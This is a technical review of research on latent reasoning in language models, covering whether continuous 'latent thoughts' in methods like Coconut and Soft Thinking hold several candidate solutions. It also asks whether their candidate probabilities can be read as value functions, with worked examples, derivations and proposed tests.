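*The Illusion of Superposition?* examines this in QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, on 500 competition-style mathematics problems. At every fiftieth step, the researchers ran the model once with the mixture and once with only the embedding of its most probable word. The hidden states from the two runs had an average cosine similarity of 0.996. Projecting them onto the vocabulary gave nearly the same word probabilities at every layer, with a KL divergence of at most about 0.1, falling to about 0.0001 in the middle layers. The researchers also compared whole solutions produced by Soft Thinking and by ordinary decoding,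 and found almost identical entropy at each layer. Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are, and is zero when one word has all the probability.

QwQ-32B therefore processes the mixtures almost like single words, mostly because one word usually has nearly all the weight. The weights had an average entropy of 0.18 nats, about that of a choice between two words with probabilities of 0.956 and 0.044. Many mixtures also combine punctuation or formatting, such as "(" and "{", and continuing from both wouldn't mean exploring two solutions. The paper acknowledges both points.

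The researchers tried stronger mixtures on the smaller Qwen2-1.5B, using equal parts of randomly chosen words. Entropy fell steeply in the last layers however many words they mixed, but it stayed high in a copy of the network with random weights. They conclude that ordinary training teaches a model to commit to one word. But the last layers have to select a next word, so a fall there doesn't show that the middle layers had lost the other candidates. The mixed words were also random, so the model had no sensible alternatives to develop in parallel.

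QwQ-32B can handle inputs that mix several words, but it doesn't seem to benefit from them, and its accuracy shows no sign of a useful search over candidates. It solved 97.1% of the problems with ordinary decoding and 96.5% to 96.8% with Soft Thinking, which used up to 7% fewer tokens. When the researchers gave the three most probable words equal weight at every step, so that the inputs were real mixtures, it solved 94.0% and needed 25% more tokens.

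### Fine-tuned GPT-2 finds the answer early

A model trained to use latent thoughts might do better. The same study fine-tuned GPT-2 on ProsQA with Coconut's curriculum, and the model answered 99.0% of the puzzles correctly with six latent thoughts and 96.6% with none. This 2.4-point drop is larger than the 0.2 points that *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* found, but still small.

The researchers projected each thought onto the vocabulary to see what it contained, and divided the names in the puzzle into four groups: the correct next node, its wrong neighbours, the final answer, and everything else. In a breadth-first search, the next node and its neighbours should rank highest at first. In Coconut, the final answer ranked highest at every position measured. In a GPT-2 that wrote out its reasoning, the correct next node ranked highest until the final step. The researchers conclude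 that Coconut solves the puzzle in one pass through the layers, then copies the answer through its latent thoughts.

This is compatible with the spread Hao and colleagues saw when they forced Coconut to write the next step, because a model that has already found lempus may still assign probability to several paths for the written solution.

The latent thoughts may matter for a few puzzles. On 17 of the 500 test puzzles, the model was right with them and wrong without them. In these cases the final answer had only about 25% to 35% of the probability, and most of the rest went to names neither on the path nor next to it, which doesn't look like a breadth-first search either. If both accuracy figures come from the same 500 puzzles, the thoughts also made the model get five others wrong.

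A spread-out distribution can be misleading, as the results on PrOntoQA, the true-or-false puzzles, show. Before the first thought, the correct label had about 93% of the combined probability of "True" and "False". Its share fell to about 60% during the latent thoughts and recovered afterwards. The model had strongly favoured the right answer from the start, but someone who read only the thoughts might think it was weighing both answers.

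### Small models trained from scratch

The study's positive result comes from models with no previous language training. The researchers trained GPT-2-style transformers of different depths on a simplified ProsQA with a 40-token vocabulary. As in the earlier two-layer experiments, they trained the models to name the first node after one thought, the second after two, and so on.

| Accuracy, % | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers | 12 layers |
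|---|---|---|---|---|
| With latent thoughts | 94.5 | 96.2 | 80.7 | 61.6 |
| Without latent thoughts | 13.8 | 16.0 | 62.8 | 63.0 |

In the two-layer model, the correct next node had the highest probability during the intermediate thoughts, but its wrong neighbours also had a substantial share. The same was true of a version that first learned to write its reasoning. So learning to predict words doesn't by itself prevent superposition.

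Without its thoughts, the model's score falls to 13.8%, well below the 50% it would get by guessing between the two options. It must usually name something that isn't an option, or pick the wrong option far more often than chance. The first seems more likely, because the curriculum taught it to name nodes along the path before it had taken all its thoughts. The fall may therefore be weaker evidence that the model needs its thoughts than it looks. Comparing only the probabilities of the two options would show how much the model knows about the answer without them.

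The researchers attribute the results for 8 and 12 layers to deeper models having enough capacity to learn a shortcut. This fits the proof that extra layers can replace latent thoughts. But the 12-layer model has barely learned the task, scoring only about 12 points above guessing with or without latent thoughts. Its training may have failed for other reasons, such as too little data for its size. Fine-tuned GPT-2, which also has 12 layers, is a better example of a successful shortcut because it scores 96.6% without latent thoughts. Its language training probably helped.

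Competing neighbours in a latent thought show at most that it stores several candidates. The paper defines superposition as a hidden state that encodes a distribution over several possible continuations, so a model can meet the definition without developing any of them. The case for parallel search in two-layer models also depends on the attention measurements, which come from separately trained models of the same size.

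### Counting the solution paths in a latent thought

*LLM Latent Reasoning as Chain of Superposition* (Deng, Pang and colleagues, 2026) provides the main evidence for superposition in a pretrained model. Its method, Latent-SFT, trains a model to feed mixtures of word embeddings back in as input. An encoder compresses every two or four tokens of a written solution into one mixture, and the model learns to produce these mixtures itself. With two tokens per mixture, Llama 3.2 1B solved 52.4% of GSM8K problems using about 13 latent thoughts per problem, compared with 49.4% using about 70 tokens of written reasoning.

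To find out whether the thoughts contained more than one solution, Deng and colleagues had GPT-5 write alternative solutions for the test problems, and removed the faulty ones and near-copies. They divided each solution into segments and matched each segment to a latent thought by position. If $S_{m,t}$ is the set of tokens in solution $m$ that belong to thought $t$, and $p_t$ is the thought's word distribution, the solution's score over $T$ thoughts is

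$$s_m = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \sum_{x \in S_{m,t}} p_t(x)$$

They count only each thought's 100 most probable tokens and add a tiny constant so that the logarithm always exists. Softmax turns the scores into shares $P_m$ that sum to one, and the effective number of paths is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_m P_m \log P_m\Big)$$

The measure is 1 when one solution has the entire share and 4 when four solutions have equal shares. The average was between three and four. Deng and colleagues count anything above 1.7 as parallel reasoning, to allow for solutions that overlap. They describe 1.7 as roughly a 70–30 split between two paths, although that split gives 1.84.

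This allowance is too small, because a model that follows one solution can easily exceed it. Suppose two solutions have the same tokens, and so the same probabilities, at five of six thoughts. At the remaining thought, the model gives the first solution's tokens a probability of 0.8 and the second's 0.01, a preference of 80 to 1. But averaging over all six thoughts reduces the difference in score to $\log(80)/6 = 0.73$, so the shares are 0.67 and 0.33 and $N_{\text{eff}}$ is 1.88. With three alternatives like the second solution, $N_{\text{eff}}$ would be 3.8, within the reported range.

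Solutions to the same arithmetic problem overlap a lot, since they contain the same given numbers, the same operators and usually the same final answer. Deng and colleagues also found more parallelism when each thought replaced four tokens instead of two. But longer segments share more tokens, which would raise the measured parallelism even if the model still followed one solution. Compression also spreads out each thought's distribution, because a thought that stands for four tokens of a single solution has to divide its probability among them.

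$N_{\text{eff}}$ would also reach its maximum if a latent thought contained no information about which solution the model was following, because every solution would then get the same score. Useful controls would be to compute $N_{\text{eff}}$ for a model that writes one solution in words, or to score invalid solutions built from the same numbers.

Even a valid count of stored solutions wouldn't show that the model is searching. The score adds up the evidence from each thought separately, so it would stay the same if the thoughts and their matching segments were reordered in the same way. It therefore can't show whether an intermediate result in one thought produces the same solution's next result in a later thought. A researcher could test this by removing a number that occurs in only one solution and checking whether that solution's later numbers disappear while those of the other solutions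 remain.

### Leaning towards an answer before committing to it

A model's output can favour one answer while its latent thoughts still contain another. Li and colleagues report such a gap in Coconut and CODI, using GPT-2, Llama 3 1B and Qwen3-4B. They chose StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions such as whether a dog would respond to a bell before a grey seal. They ran each question several times with random sampling and kept those that produced both answers. At each latent thought $t$, they measured

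$$SS(t) = \min\big(p_{\text{yes}}(t),\, p_{\text{no}}(t)\big)$$

The score is 0.5 when both answers have equal support and close to 0 when one dominates.

Li and colleagues obtained the two probabilities in two ways. When they scored "yes" and "no" as the model's written answer, $SS$ was low from the first thought onwards, so the output favoured one answer early. This agrees with the early-stopping results, in which some models needed few or no latent thoughts to settle on an answer. When they used a probe on the latent thought, $SS$ was much higher and fell only at the last thought. It was also higher in CODI than in Coconut. They conclude that the thoughts still support the other answer after the output has started to favour one.

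The conclusion depends on what the probe measures, and the paper describes the probe in two ways. The main text describes a fixed prompt that turns the latent thought into next-word probabilities, while the appendix describes a logistic regression trained to predict which answer a run will end with. On balanced data, a trained probe that finds no relevant information gives each answer a probability of about 0.5, and this even split produces the highest possible score. In that case, the high values would mean that the early thoughts contain too little information to predict the final answer, not that they store both answers.

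The random sampling makes this more of a concern. Coconut and CODI don't generate words between latent thoughts, so every run of the same question produces the same thoughts unless something adds noise to the loop. The runs then differ only in the words sampled afterwards, and no probe could predict from the thoughts which runs would end in "yes".

The finding that the model's outputs favour one answer early is more reliable, because it uses the model's own answer probabilities. It is also a reason not to treat those probabilities as a full account of what a latent thought contains. But a yes-or-no question gives the model no neighbouring nodes to expand, so even a latent thought that stored both answers would not show that the model was searching.

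## When is a probability over candidates a value function?

Hao and colleagues end Coconut's latent mode early and define the probability it then gives to naming a candidate next as a value function. Any model that assigns probabilities to next steps has a policy, but a policy coincides with a value function only under certain conditions, which can be derived from the training loss.

### Policies and values on a graph

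The definitions come from reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. In a ProsQA puzzle, the state $s$ is the question together with the node reached so far, and an action $a$ follows one arrow to a next node. Suppose that reaching the target earns a reward of 1 and everything else earns 0. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the expected reward for taking action $a$ and following $\pi$ from then on. *Q-SFT* (2024), which proposes a way of training language models by reinforcement learning, gives the usual definitions of the two kinds of value:

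$$V^{\pi}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid s)\,Q^{\pi}(s,a), \qquad V^{*}(s) = \max_a Q^{*}(s,a)$$

Here, the value $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the chance that policy $\pi$ reaches the target from $s$. $Q^{*}$ and $V^{*}$ are the values under the best possible policy, so $V^{*}(s)$ is 1 if any path leads from $s$ to the target and 0 if none does. Each arrow always leads to the same node, so the value of a step is the value of the node it leads to.

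The fuller puzzle about Tom shows how much the two values can differ. Tom is a terpus and a dumpus, and dumpus is a dead end. Terpus leads to brimpus, gerpus, fompus and lorpus. Brimpus leads to the target, lempus. Gerpus leads to brimpus and to lorpus, which is a dead end. Fompus leads only to another dead end. The last column is for a solver that picks among the available arrows at random.

| Node | Optimal value | Value under random choice |
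|---|---|---|
| Tom | 1 | 0.19 |
| terpus | 1 | 0.38 |
| brimpus | 1 | 1 |
| gerpus | 1 | 0.5 |
| fompus | 0 | 0 |
| lorpus | 0 | 0 |

Hao and colleagues seem to mean the optimal value. They call a node correct if it can lead to the target, and say that such a node should ideally get a high value.

### Probabilities as scores in tree search

Researchers scored steps by their probability before Coconut. In tree search, a language model proposes several next steps, a program scores them, and the model extends the most promising ones. *Generative AI Act II* (Xia, Qin and colleagues, 2025) lists the scores these programs use and calls them all value functions. A program can ask the model to judge a step, train a separate model to judge it, or count how often the step recurs across samples. It can also complete the solution from that step many times and record how often the answer is right, which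 estimates $V^{\pi}$ directly. Finally, it can use the probability that the generator gave the step. The survey's examples of this last method include a 2023 paper led by Hao, so the Coconut paper's terminology has a precedent.

In this usage, though, "value function" means little more than the number that decides which node to extend, and a probability can do that job without estimating success. Pendurkar and Sharon (2026), in *Policy-Guided Search on Tree-of-Thoughts for Efficient Problem Solving*, use the same probabilities and treat them explicitly as a policy. Their method, Levin tree search, always extends the node with the lowest cost:

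$$\mathrm{cost}(s) = \frac{g(s)}{\pi(s)}$$

Here $g(s)$ is the node's depth and $\pi(s)$ is the product of the probabilities of the steps leading to it. The number of nodes the search extends before it reaches a finished solution is at most the lowest cost of any finished solution in the tree. If a finished solution lies three steps deep and has a probability of 0.6, the search needs at most 3/0.6 = 5 extensions. At the same depth with a probability of 0.01, the limit is 300.

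This guarantee holds whatever the probabilities mean. The search is slower if the policy gives the right path a low probability, and the bound covers wrong solutions as well as right ones. On three tasks, including PrOntoQA, the method was about as accurate as depth-first search and beam search, or more accurate, with the same small budget of model calls. So probabilities can guide a search well without being estimates of value. Along a path to the target, $\pi(s)$ shrinks with every uncertain step, while the optimal value stays at 1.

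### What Coconut's loss rewards

Hao and colleagues give a definition and no derivation. An argument that would justify it has to run roughly as follows:

1. Training makes the candidate probability $P_k(c)$ match the chance that $c$ is the next node in the written solution.
2. That chance is the same as the chance that $c$ leads to the target.
3. So $P_k(c)$ estimates the optimal value of $c$.

The loss does support the claim about the next node. After $k$ thoughts, the loss on the tokens of a name adds up to $-\log P_k(c)$, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Now take all the puzzles that the model can't tell apart at this point, and let $q(c)$ be the fraction of them in which the written solution names $c$ next. The average loss on the name is

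$$-\sum_c q(c)\log P_k(c) = -\sum_c q(c)\log q(c) + \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, P_k)$$

The model can't change the first term on the right. The second is zero when $P_k(c) = q(c)$ for every candidate $c$ and positive otherwise, so the model minimizes the loss by giving each node a probability equal to how often it comes next in the written solution. The loss doesn't depend on whether other nodes could also have led to the target.

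A real model may not reach that minimum. Each training puzzle appears five times per stage, always with the same written solution, so the model can also lower its training loss by memorising which of two equally good nodes the solution uses. This would make it overconfident on new puzzles.

The minimum also applies only while the loss includes the next step, and in the schedule from *The Illusion of Superposition?* the loss stops including it at epoch 30. Hao and colleagues then pick the checkpoint with the best accuracy in the last stage, which does nothing to keep the probabilities after one or two thoughts accurate. The calibration of those probabilities therefore has to be measured.

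### From next step to value

Suppose nevertheless that the model is perfectly calibrated, so that $P_k(c) = q(c)$. Among the puzzles it can't tell apart, let $v(c)$ be the fraction in which $c$ leads to the target. This is the best estimate of the optimal value that such a model could make. The next node of a written solution always leads to the target, so $q(c)$ can't be larger than $v(c)$. It is smaller whenever $c$ sometimes leads to the target but the solution goes another way. Adding up the differences over all candidates gives

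$$\sum_c \big[v(c) - q(c)\big] = \mathbb{E}[M] - 1$$

where $M$ is the number of candidates that lead to the target. The right-hand side is zero only if exactly one candidate does so in every puzzle. In that case the probability of being the next node and the chance of leading to the target are the same number, and the value reading is correct.

The small puzzle about Tom is a case of this kind, because terpus leads to lempus and fompus doesn't. Suppose a model that can't compute far enough ahead assigns terpus a probability of 0.6. The optimal value of terpus is 1, but 0.6 may still be a good estimate, just as a forecast of a 60% chance of rain can be good on a day when it rains.

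With more than one good candidate, the two numbers separate. In the fuller puzzle, the candidates after two thoughts are the four children of terpus, and two of them can reach lempus. What a perfectly calibrated model reports then depends on how the dataset's solutions choose between valid routes:

| Candidate | Optimal value | Probability, if solutions pick either route equally often | Probability, if solutions always take the shorter route |
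|---|---|---|---|
| brimpus | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| gerpus | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| fompus | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| lorpus | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With an even choice between two good nodes, the probabilities still separate the good nodes from the bad, but each good node gets half its value. With three good nodes, each would get a third. A probability of 0.33, such as the one Coconut gave to lempus in the puzzle about Alex, could mean that the node has a one-in-three chance of leading to the target, or that it and two other nodes all certainly lead there.

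If solutions always take the shorter route, as the solution to this puzzle does, the probabilities don't even rank the candidates by value, because gerpus gets the same probability as a dead end.

The value reading could explain why brimpus comes first if shorter routes are more valuable. Reinforcement learning often multiplies a reward by a factor slightly below 1 for every step needed to reach it. With a factor of 0.9, brimpus has a value of 0.9 because it is one arrow from lempus, and gerpus has a value of 0.81 because it is two arrows away. But gerpus should then be close behind brimpus and far ahead of fompus and lorpus.

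To know how far a calibrated model's probabilities would fall short of values on ProsQA, someone would have to count the good candidates in each puzzle. The average of 1.6 shortest paths per puzzle doesn't give $M$ directly, because two shortest paths may share their next node, which makes $M$ smaller, and a detour like the one through gerpus makes $M$ larger without being a shortest path.

A probability can also be higher than the candidate's value. If the model has already written "Every fompus is a", the only true continuation is yerpus, so yerpus should get a probability near 1 even though its value is 0. The rule that $q(c)$ never exceeds $v(c)$ doesn't help here, because a written solution to this puzzle would never mention fompus. This doesn't affect the first name after a latent thought, which is the one Hao and colleagues measured, but it means we can't treat every later word's probability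 as a value.

Measurements of the latent thoughts fit both a value function, which would favour every node that can reach the target, and a model of the written solution, which would favour only the nodes that the solution uses. In the Coconut models of *Reasoning by Superposition*, the first thought's inner product averaged 6.6 with nodes on the best path and 5.2 with all the nodes that the search had just reached. By the fourth thought, the averages were 9.3 and 2.2. Either a value function or a model of the written solution would produce a gap like this, because the published averages don't separate nodes on longer valid routes from dead ends.

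### When ratios of probabilities do give differences in value

There is a kind of training after which a policy does contain information about value. Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning rewards a policy for success and also for keeping its choices spread out, with a constant $\beta$ that sets the weight of the second goal. As Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, explain, the best policy under this objective is

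$$\pi^{*}(a \mid s) = \exp\!\left(\frac{Q^{*}(s,a) - V^{*}(s)}{\beta}\right), \qquad V^{*}(s) = \beta \log \sum_a \exp\!\left(\frac{Q^{*}(s,a)}{\beta}\right)$$

These are "soft" versions of $Q^{*}$ and $V^{*}$. They include the bonus for spreading out later choices, and the sum of exponentials replaces the plain maximum. As $\beta$ approaches zero, they turn into the ordinary versions. Dividing the probabilities of two actions in the same state cancels $V^{*}(s)$:

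$$Q^{*}(s,a) - Q^{*}(s,b) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(a \mid s)}{\pi^{*}(b \mid s)}$$

If a policy of this kind gives one candidate probability 0.6 and another 0.3, the first candidate's value is higher by $\beta \log 2$, or about $0.69\beta$. The probabilities determine only this difference, because a constant added to every value cancels out. With $\beta = 1$, the two values could be 0.9 and 0.21, or 0.7 and 0.01.

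Suppose a policy with $\beta = 0.2$ earns 1 for reaching lempus, and ignore the bonuses for later choices. The children of terpus then have soft values of 1, 1, 0 and 0. Each good child is $e^{1/0.2}$, or about 148, times as probable as each bad one, so the probabilities are 0.497, 0.497, 0.003 and 0.003. These are almost the same as the 0.5, 0.5, 0 and 0 in the table, but here we can recover the true difference in value from the ratio, because $0.2 \times \log 148$ is about 1. Each child would have a probability of 0.25 if all four led to lempus, and also if none did.

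Calculating the difference also requires knowing $\beta$. Anyone running a language model can divide its scores by a number called the temperature before softmax. A temperature of 2 turns a probability ratio of 2 into 1.41 without changing the model, so the formula with the original $\beta$ would return half the original difference.

Rafailov and colleagues conclude that a language model is always the optimal soft Q-function for some reward, which at first seems to settle the matter for Coconut as well. In their proof, they treat the model's scores as $Q^{*}$, compute $V^{*}$ from them, and work backwards to the reward that would make those scores optimal. In the simplest version, the reward for writing token $a$ is $Q^{*}(s,a) - V^{*}(s')$, where $s'$ is the text with $a$ added.

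For example, if the scores are log-probabilities and $\beta = 1$, their exponentials add up to 1 in every state, so $V^{*}$ is zero everywhere and the reward for each token is its log-probability. The model is therefore optimal for the goal of writing text to which it assigns high probability. The same is true of a network with random weights. The result does not show that the reward is related to reaching lempus. The reward is also not unique, because adding a constant to all the scores in one state leaves the probabilities unchanged but changes $Q^{*}$ and the reward.

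*LC-ERD* (2026) makes the stronger claim that ordinary next-token prediction gives a model soft Q-functions for a reward implied by the training data, and that this reward reflects the data's logical consistency. The proof shows that next-token prediction has the same best solutions as inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from an expert's choices. But inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the expert was pursuing a reward soft-optimally. If someone trained a model on solutions that all ended at the wrong node, the same algebra would give a reward for ending there. On ProsQA, it would give a reward that is much higher for brimpus than for gerpus, because the written solutions strongly favor brimpus.

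Coconut's supervised training doesn't meet the condition because it contains no reward for reaching the target and no bonus for keeping choices spread out. If the program that wrote the solutions always takes the shortest route, it could be treated as an optimal policy with a penalty per step and $\beta$ close to zero, but its ratios of 1 to 0 don't show how much worse the other candidates are. Coconut's intermediate probabilities, such as the 0.33 it gives lempus, come from the model's uncertainty about which node comes next in the data, not from a trade-off between reward and variety.

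### Training that does put value into the scores

The main subject of Rafailov and colleagues' paper is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses where people preferred one to the other. It also holds the model close to a frozen starting version, the reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. For the optimal policy,

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^{*}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)} = r(s,a) + V^{*}(s') - V^{*}(s)$$

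where $r(s,a)$ is the immediate reward. The right-hand side is the token's advantage: how much better or worse things look after writing it. The comparison with the reference matters. If a trained model gives two candidates 0.6 and 0.3 and the reference gave them 0.6 and 0.3 too, their advantages are equal, and the preference for the first is just a habit from before.

Rafailov and colleagues tried this on Pythia 2.8B, trained to summarise Reddit posts. In one example, they put two mistakes, a salary of 250,000 and a management position, into a summary of a post about a job offer. The token scores singled out both mistakes and changed little elsewhere. The theory also implies that searching for the most probable response under such a policy is equivalent to searching for the most valuable one. Keeping five partial responses at each step improved the summaries' win rate by 10% to 15%, but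 keeping more made the summaries much longer and lowered the win rate again. One example and one search experiment are modest evidence, but they come from a model trained by comparing good responses with bad ones.

*Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) is a closer parallel to ProsQA. It studies models that write paths through a graph. One of its methods, Q-learning, trains the model's scores before softmax to approximate $Q$. The model gets a reward whenever it reaches the target and a penalty whenever it steps between nodes that have no arrow between them. After ideal training with this method and no discount for longer routes, brimpus and gerpus would both have high scores, and fompus and lorpus would have low ones. Even then, the scores would hold the values, not the probabilities. Softmax would make the probabilities add up to 1, so two equally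 good candidates would again have to share that total.

*Q-SFT* modifies the supervised loss so that token probabilities "directly translate to Q-values", according to its abstract. The paper describes value learning as very different from next-token prediction, and notes that earlier methods therefore added separate value outputs with new weights. Neither the modified loss nor the separate outputs would be necessary if supervised training on good solutions already turned probabilities into values.

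### A parent can't be worth less than its child

The definition of optimal value also provides a check on the numbers from the puzzle about Alex. Hao and colleagues don't make this comparison; it follows from the definition and two of their published probabilities. If a child can reach the target, so can its parent, by stepping to that child. A node's optimal value is therefore at least as high as that of any of its children:

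$$V^{*}(\text{parent}) = \max_{\text{children } c} V^{*}(c)$$

After one latent thought, lempus had the highest probability, 0.33, so grimpus had at most 0.33. After two thoughts, rorpus, a child of grimpus, had 0.87. The probabilities of grimpus and rorpus can't both be optimal values.

The best reply is that 0.33 and 0.87 are estimates made at different times. The second comes after another latent thought, and rorpus is closer to the target, so 0.87 is the better-informed estimate. This fits Hao and colleagues' explanation that nodes near the target are easier to judge. An estimate can reasonably rise from 0.33 to 0.87 in a single puzzle, and if the model had evaluated grimpus again after the second thought, it might have rated it as highly as rorpus.

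That reply removes the contradiction, but it leaves no single value function that covers both rorpus and grimpus. After two thoughts, rorpus has a probability of 0.87, so grimpus and all the other names share at most 0.13. A value function would have to give both nodes a high value at once, which the candidate probabilities can't do. At best, they compare the possible next nodes, separately after each thought.

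The check doesn't favour the policy reading either. The jump to 0.87 was too large to follow from the first distribution, so that distribution was also inaccurate as a prediction of the written solution, and the error needs the same explanation.

The second thought may not have made the model better informed. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained models to answer ProsQA questions either directly or after latent thoughts, so that both modes had the same training data. Coconut was equally accurate in the two modes, on both GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. The thoughts might still help a model name a middle step, which these accuracies don't measure. But the rise to 0.87 could also have another cause, such as fewer plausible routes being left to choose from. One puzzle isn't enough to tell, but over many puzzles, well-calibrated estimates shouldn't keep rising on average from a parent to its best child, so a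 consistent rise would count against reading the probabilities as a value function.

### How wording changes the numbers

A candidate's probability belongs to a string of tokens, although the argument so far has treated it as belonging to the node. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West et al., 2021) studied how this affects GPT-2 and GPT-3 on multiple-choice questions. One question asks what someone should use to submerge himself in water, and the right option is "whirlpool bath". A model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", which also answers the question but isn't an option, and leave so little for "whirlpool bath" that the wrong option "puddle" gets a higher probability.

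The frequency of a wording has a similar effect. When asked for the most populous nation in North America, GPT-3 ranks "USA" above "Canada" but "U.S. of A." below it, even though "USA" and "U.S. of A." name the same country.

ProsQA limits these problems because each node has one invented name and the solutions use one sentence pattern. A name's frequency within a puzzle can still affect its probability. In the fuller puzzle about Tom, two sentences begin "Every gerpus" and one begins "Every brimpus", so a model that partly copies from the question would tend to give gerpus more probability, whether or not gerpus leads to lempus.

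Arithmetic steps can be written in more ways. Suppose a model gives a correct step a total probability of 0.6, split equally between "10 × 3 = 30" and "3 × 10 = 30", and gives a wrong step 0.4 in a single wording. The wrong step then has the most probable wording, at 0.4 compared with 0.3 for each correct one. To score the correct step fairly, a researcher has to add up the probabilities of all its wordings.

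A name's length affects its probability because each extra token multiplies that probability by a number below 1. If a model gives each token 0.95, a two-token name gets 0.90 and a four-token name gets 0.81. A common correction averages the log-probability per token, but this can overcorrect. For example, a one-token name with a probability of 0.30 is more likely than a three-token name with 0.6 per token, which has a total probability of 0.22. After averaging and converting back from logs, the longer name scores higher, at 0.6 to 0.30, and the two scores are no longer probabilities of anything the model might write.

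Holtzman and colleagues propose dividing by how probable the answer would be without the specific question:

$$\text{score}(y) = \frac{P(y \mid x)}{P(y \mid x_{\text{domain}})}$$

where $x$ is the full prompt and $x_{\text{domain}}$ is a short generic one, such as "the answer is:". On CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, this raised the accuracy of the largest GPT-3 from 61.0% to 66.7%. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the best continuation of a passage, it lowered accuracy from 57.6% to 53.5%, while averaging over tokens raised it to 77.2%. No single correction works everywhere. The corrected score is also only useful for ranking. An answer that rises from 0.01 to 0.03 when the model sees the question scores 3, which can't be a chance of success.

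Sometimes competing wordings can't change which candidate ranks first. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) points out that this is true when the total probability of all strings outside the list is smaller than the gap between the top two candidates. Coconut's 0.87 for rorpus meets this condition whatever the other candidates' probabilities were, because at most 0.13 was left over. After one thought, lempus was at 0.33, and the gap to the next category may have been small enough for other wordings to change the ranking. But the condition protects only the ranking, and a value reading also depends on the size of the probabilities.

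Researchers often ignore leftover probability and rescale the probabilities of the listed candidates to add up to 1. In the invented example with three names, terpus had 0.30, tergus 0.27 and fompus 0.36. Rescaling changes these to 0.32, 0.29 and 0.39. If the researcher leaves fompus off the list, terpus rises to 0.53, although the model and the puzzle haven't changed. The value of terpus can't depend on which other nodes someone chose to list.

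Rescaling can also make candidates look likely when the model would almost never name them. For example, probabilities of 0.002 and 0.001 become 0.67 and 0.33. *The Illusion of Superposition?* reports a rescaled probability for PrOntoQA, where the correct label's share fell to about 60% during the latent thoughts. "True" and "False" may have had very little total probability at those positions, since the model wasn't about to write either. A rescaled figure is much easier to interpret if the researcher also reports the candidates' total probability before rescaling.

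## Testing the value reading and training value estimates directly

A researcher can estimate the value of a step without using the model's candidate probability, by sampling many continuations from that step and finding the fraction that succeed. If 70 of 100 continuations from terpus reach lempus, the estimated value of terpus is 0.7. The standard error of this estimate is $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 100}$, or about 0.05, so the true rate is probably between 0.6 and 0.8.

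The count measures how well one solver does from that step, which can be well below the optimal value. On ProsQA, a short program can also calculate the optimal value exactly by following the arrows, so researchers can compare a candidate probability with two independent figures.

### Counting successes and checking calibration

For Coconut and the small puzzle about Tom, the measurement would go like this:

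1. Let the model take one latent thought, close latent mode, and record the candidate probabilities of terpus and fompus.
2. Write "Every terpus" as the start of the next step and sample 100 continuations. Do the same for "Every fompus".
3. Count a continuation as a success only if it follows arrows in the graph from that node to lempus.

The condition in step 3 matters because a fine-tuned GPT-2 like the one in *The Illusion of Superposition?* can usually give the right answer without any latent thoughts. Even after the dead end "Every fompus", such a model would probably finish with "Tom is a lempus", so counting only the answer would give that dead end a value close to 1.

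To check calibration, the researcher groups candidates with similar probabilities and compares each group's average probability with how often an event occurred. The value reading and the next-step reading concern different events. In this invented example, the probabilities are well calibrated for one and badly calibrated for the other:

| Average candidate probability | Share named next in the written solution | Share of continuations that succeeded |
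|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.35 |
| 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.97 |

A common summary is the expected calibration error, the average gap weighted by group size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\bar p_b - f_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ of the $N$ candidates are in group $b$, $\bar p_b$ is their average probability and $f_b$ is the observed frequency. With four groups of equal size, the error in the example is about 0.01 for the next step and 0.23 for success. A low error isn't sufficient, because a model that gave every candidate the average success rate would be perfectly calibrated but would give terpus and fompus the same probability.

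*How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* reports the closest published measurement. The researchers trained GPT-2 with a modified version of Coconut's curriculum and sampled 100 written continuations after each of the first five latent steps on GSM8K. For comparison, they had the model write the first steps in words without randomness and then sampled the rest. Ordinary Coconut often jumped straight to the answer when it had fewer latent thoughts than usual, which supports the earlier suspicion that late training makes it forget how to continue in words. Mixing in examples from earlier stages fixed this and raised accuracy from 34.1% to 41.1%.

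| Steps before sampling | Distinct answers: latent, written | At least one of 100 right, %: latent, written | Most common answer right, %: latent, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.4, 9.3 | 82.3, 62.2 | 44.2, 44.1 |
| 3 | 21.8, 4.2 | 75.7, 48.3 | 40.0, 42.7 |
| 5 | 15.8, 1.4 | 69.1, 44.1 | 39.4, 43.6 |

The third column is weak evidence about value, because even if each continuation has only a 5% chance of being right, at least one of 100 will be right 99% of the time. The last column is more informative. If latent steps narrowed the options by dropping those with low value, the remaining answers should increasingly agree on the right one, but the most common answer became less accurate as the options narrowed. This isn't decisive, because each extra latent step also replaces a written one, and the model may calculate less accurately in latent steps. The continuations also started from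 a whole latent thought rather than from each candidate, so we can't use them to check whether the candidate probabilities are calibrated.

### Four tests

Because the total probability is split among good candidates, a fair comparison requires scaling their values to add up to 1. The two readings agree on the small puzzle about Tom, where terpus gets 1 and fompus gets 0, but editing the puzzle can make them disagree.

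Suppose we add "Every yerpus is a zumpus" and "Every zumpus is a lempus". Fompus now leads to lempus too, but by a route one arrow longer than the one through terpus. The table gives the predictions for a model that uses the whole graph, assuming written solutions take the shorter route.

| Test | Value reading | Next-step reading |
|---|---|---|
| Add the longer route through fompus | Fompus rises from 0 to 0.5 | Fompus stays near 0 |
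| Then delete "Every zumpus is a lempus" | Fompus falls from 0.5 to 0 | Fompus stays near 0 |
| Use filler tokens (pause tokens) in place of latent thoughts | The pattern weakens, if values come from a search in the thoughts | The pattern remains, because the training text is the same |
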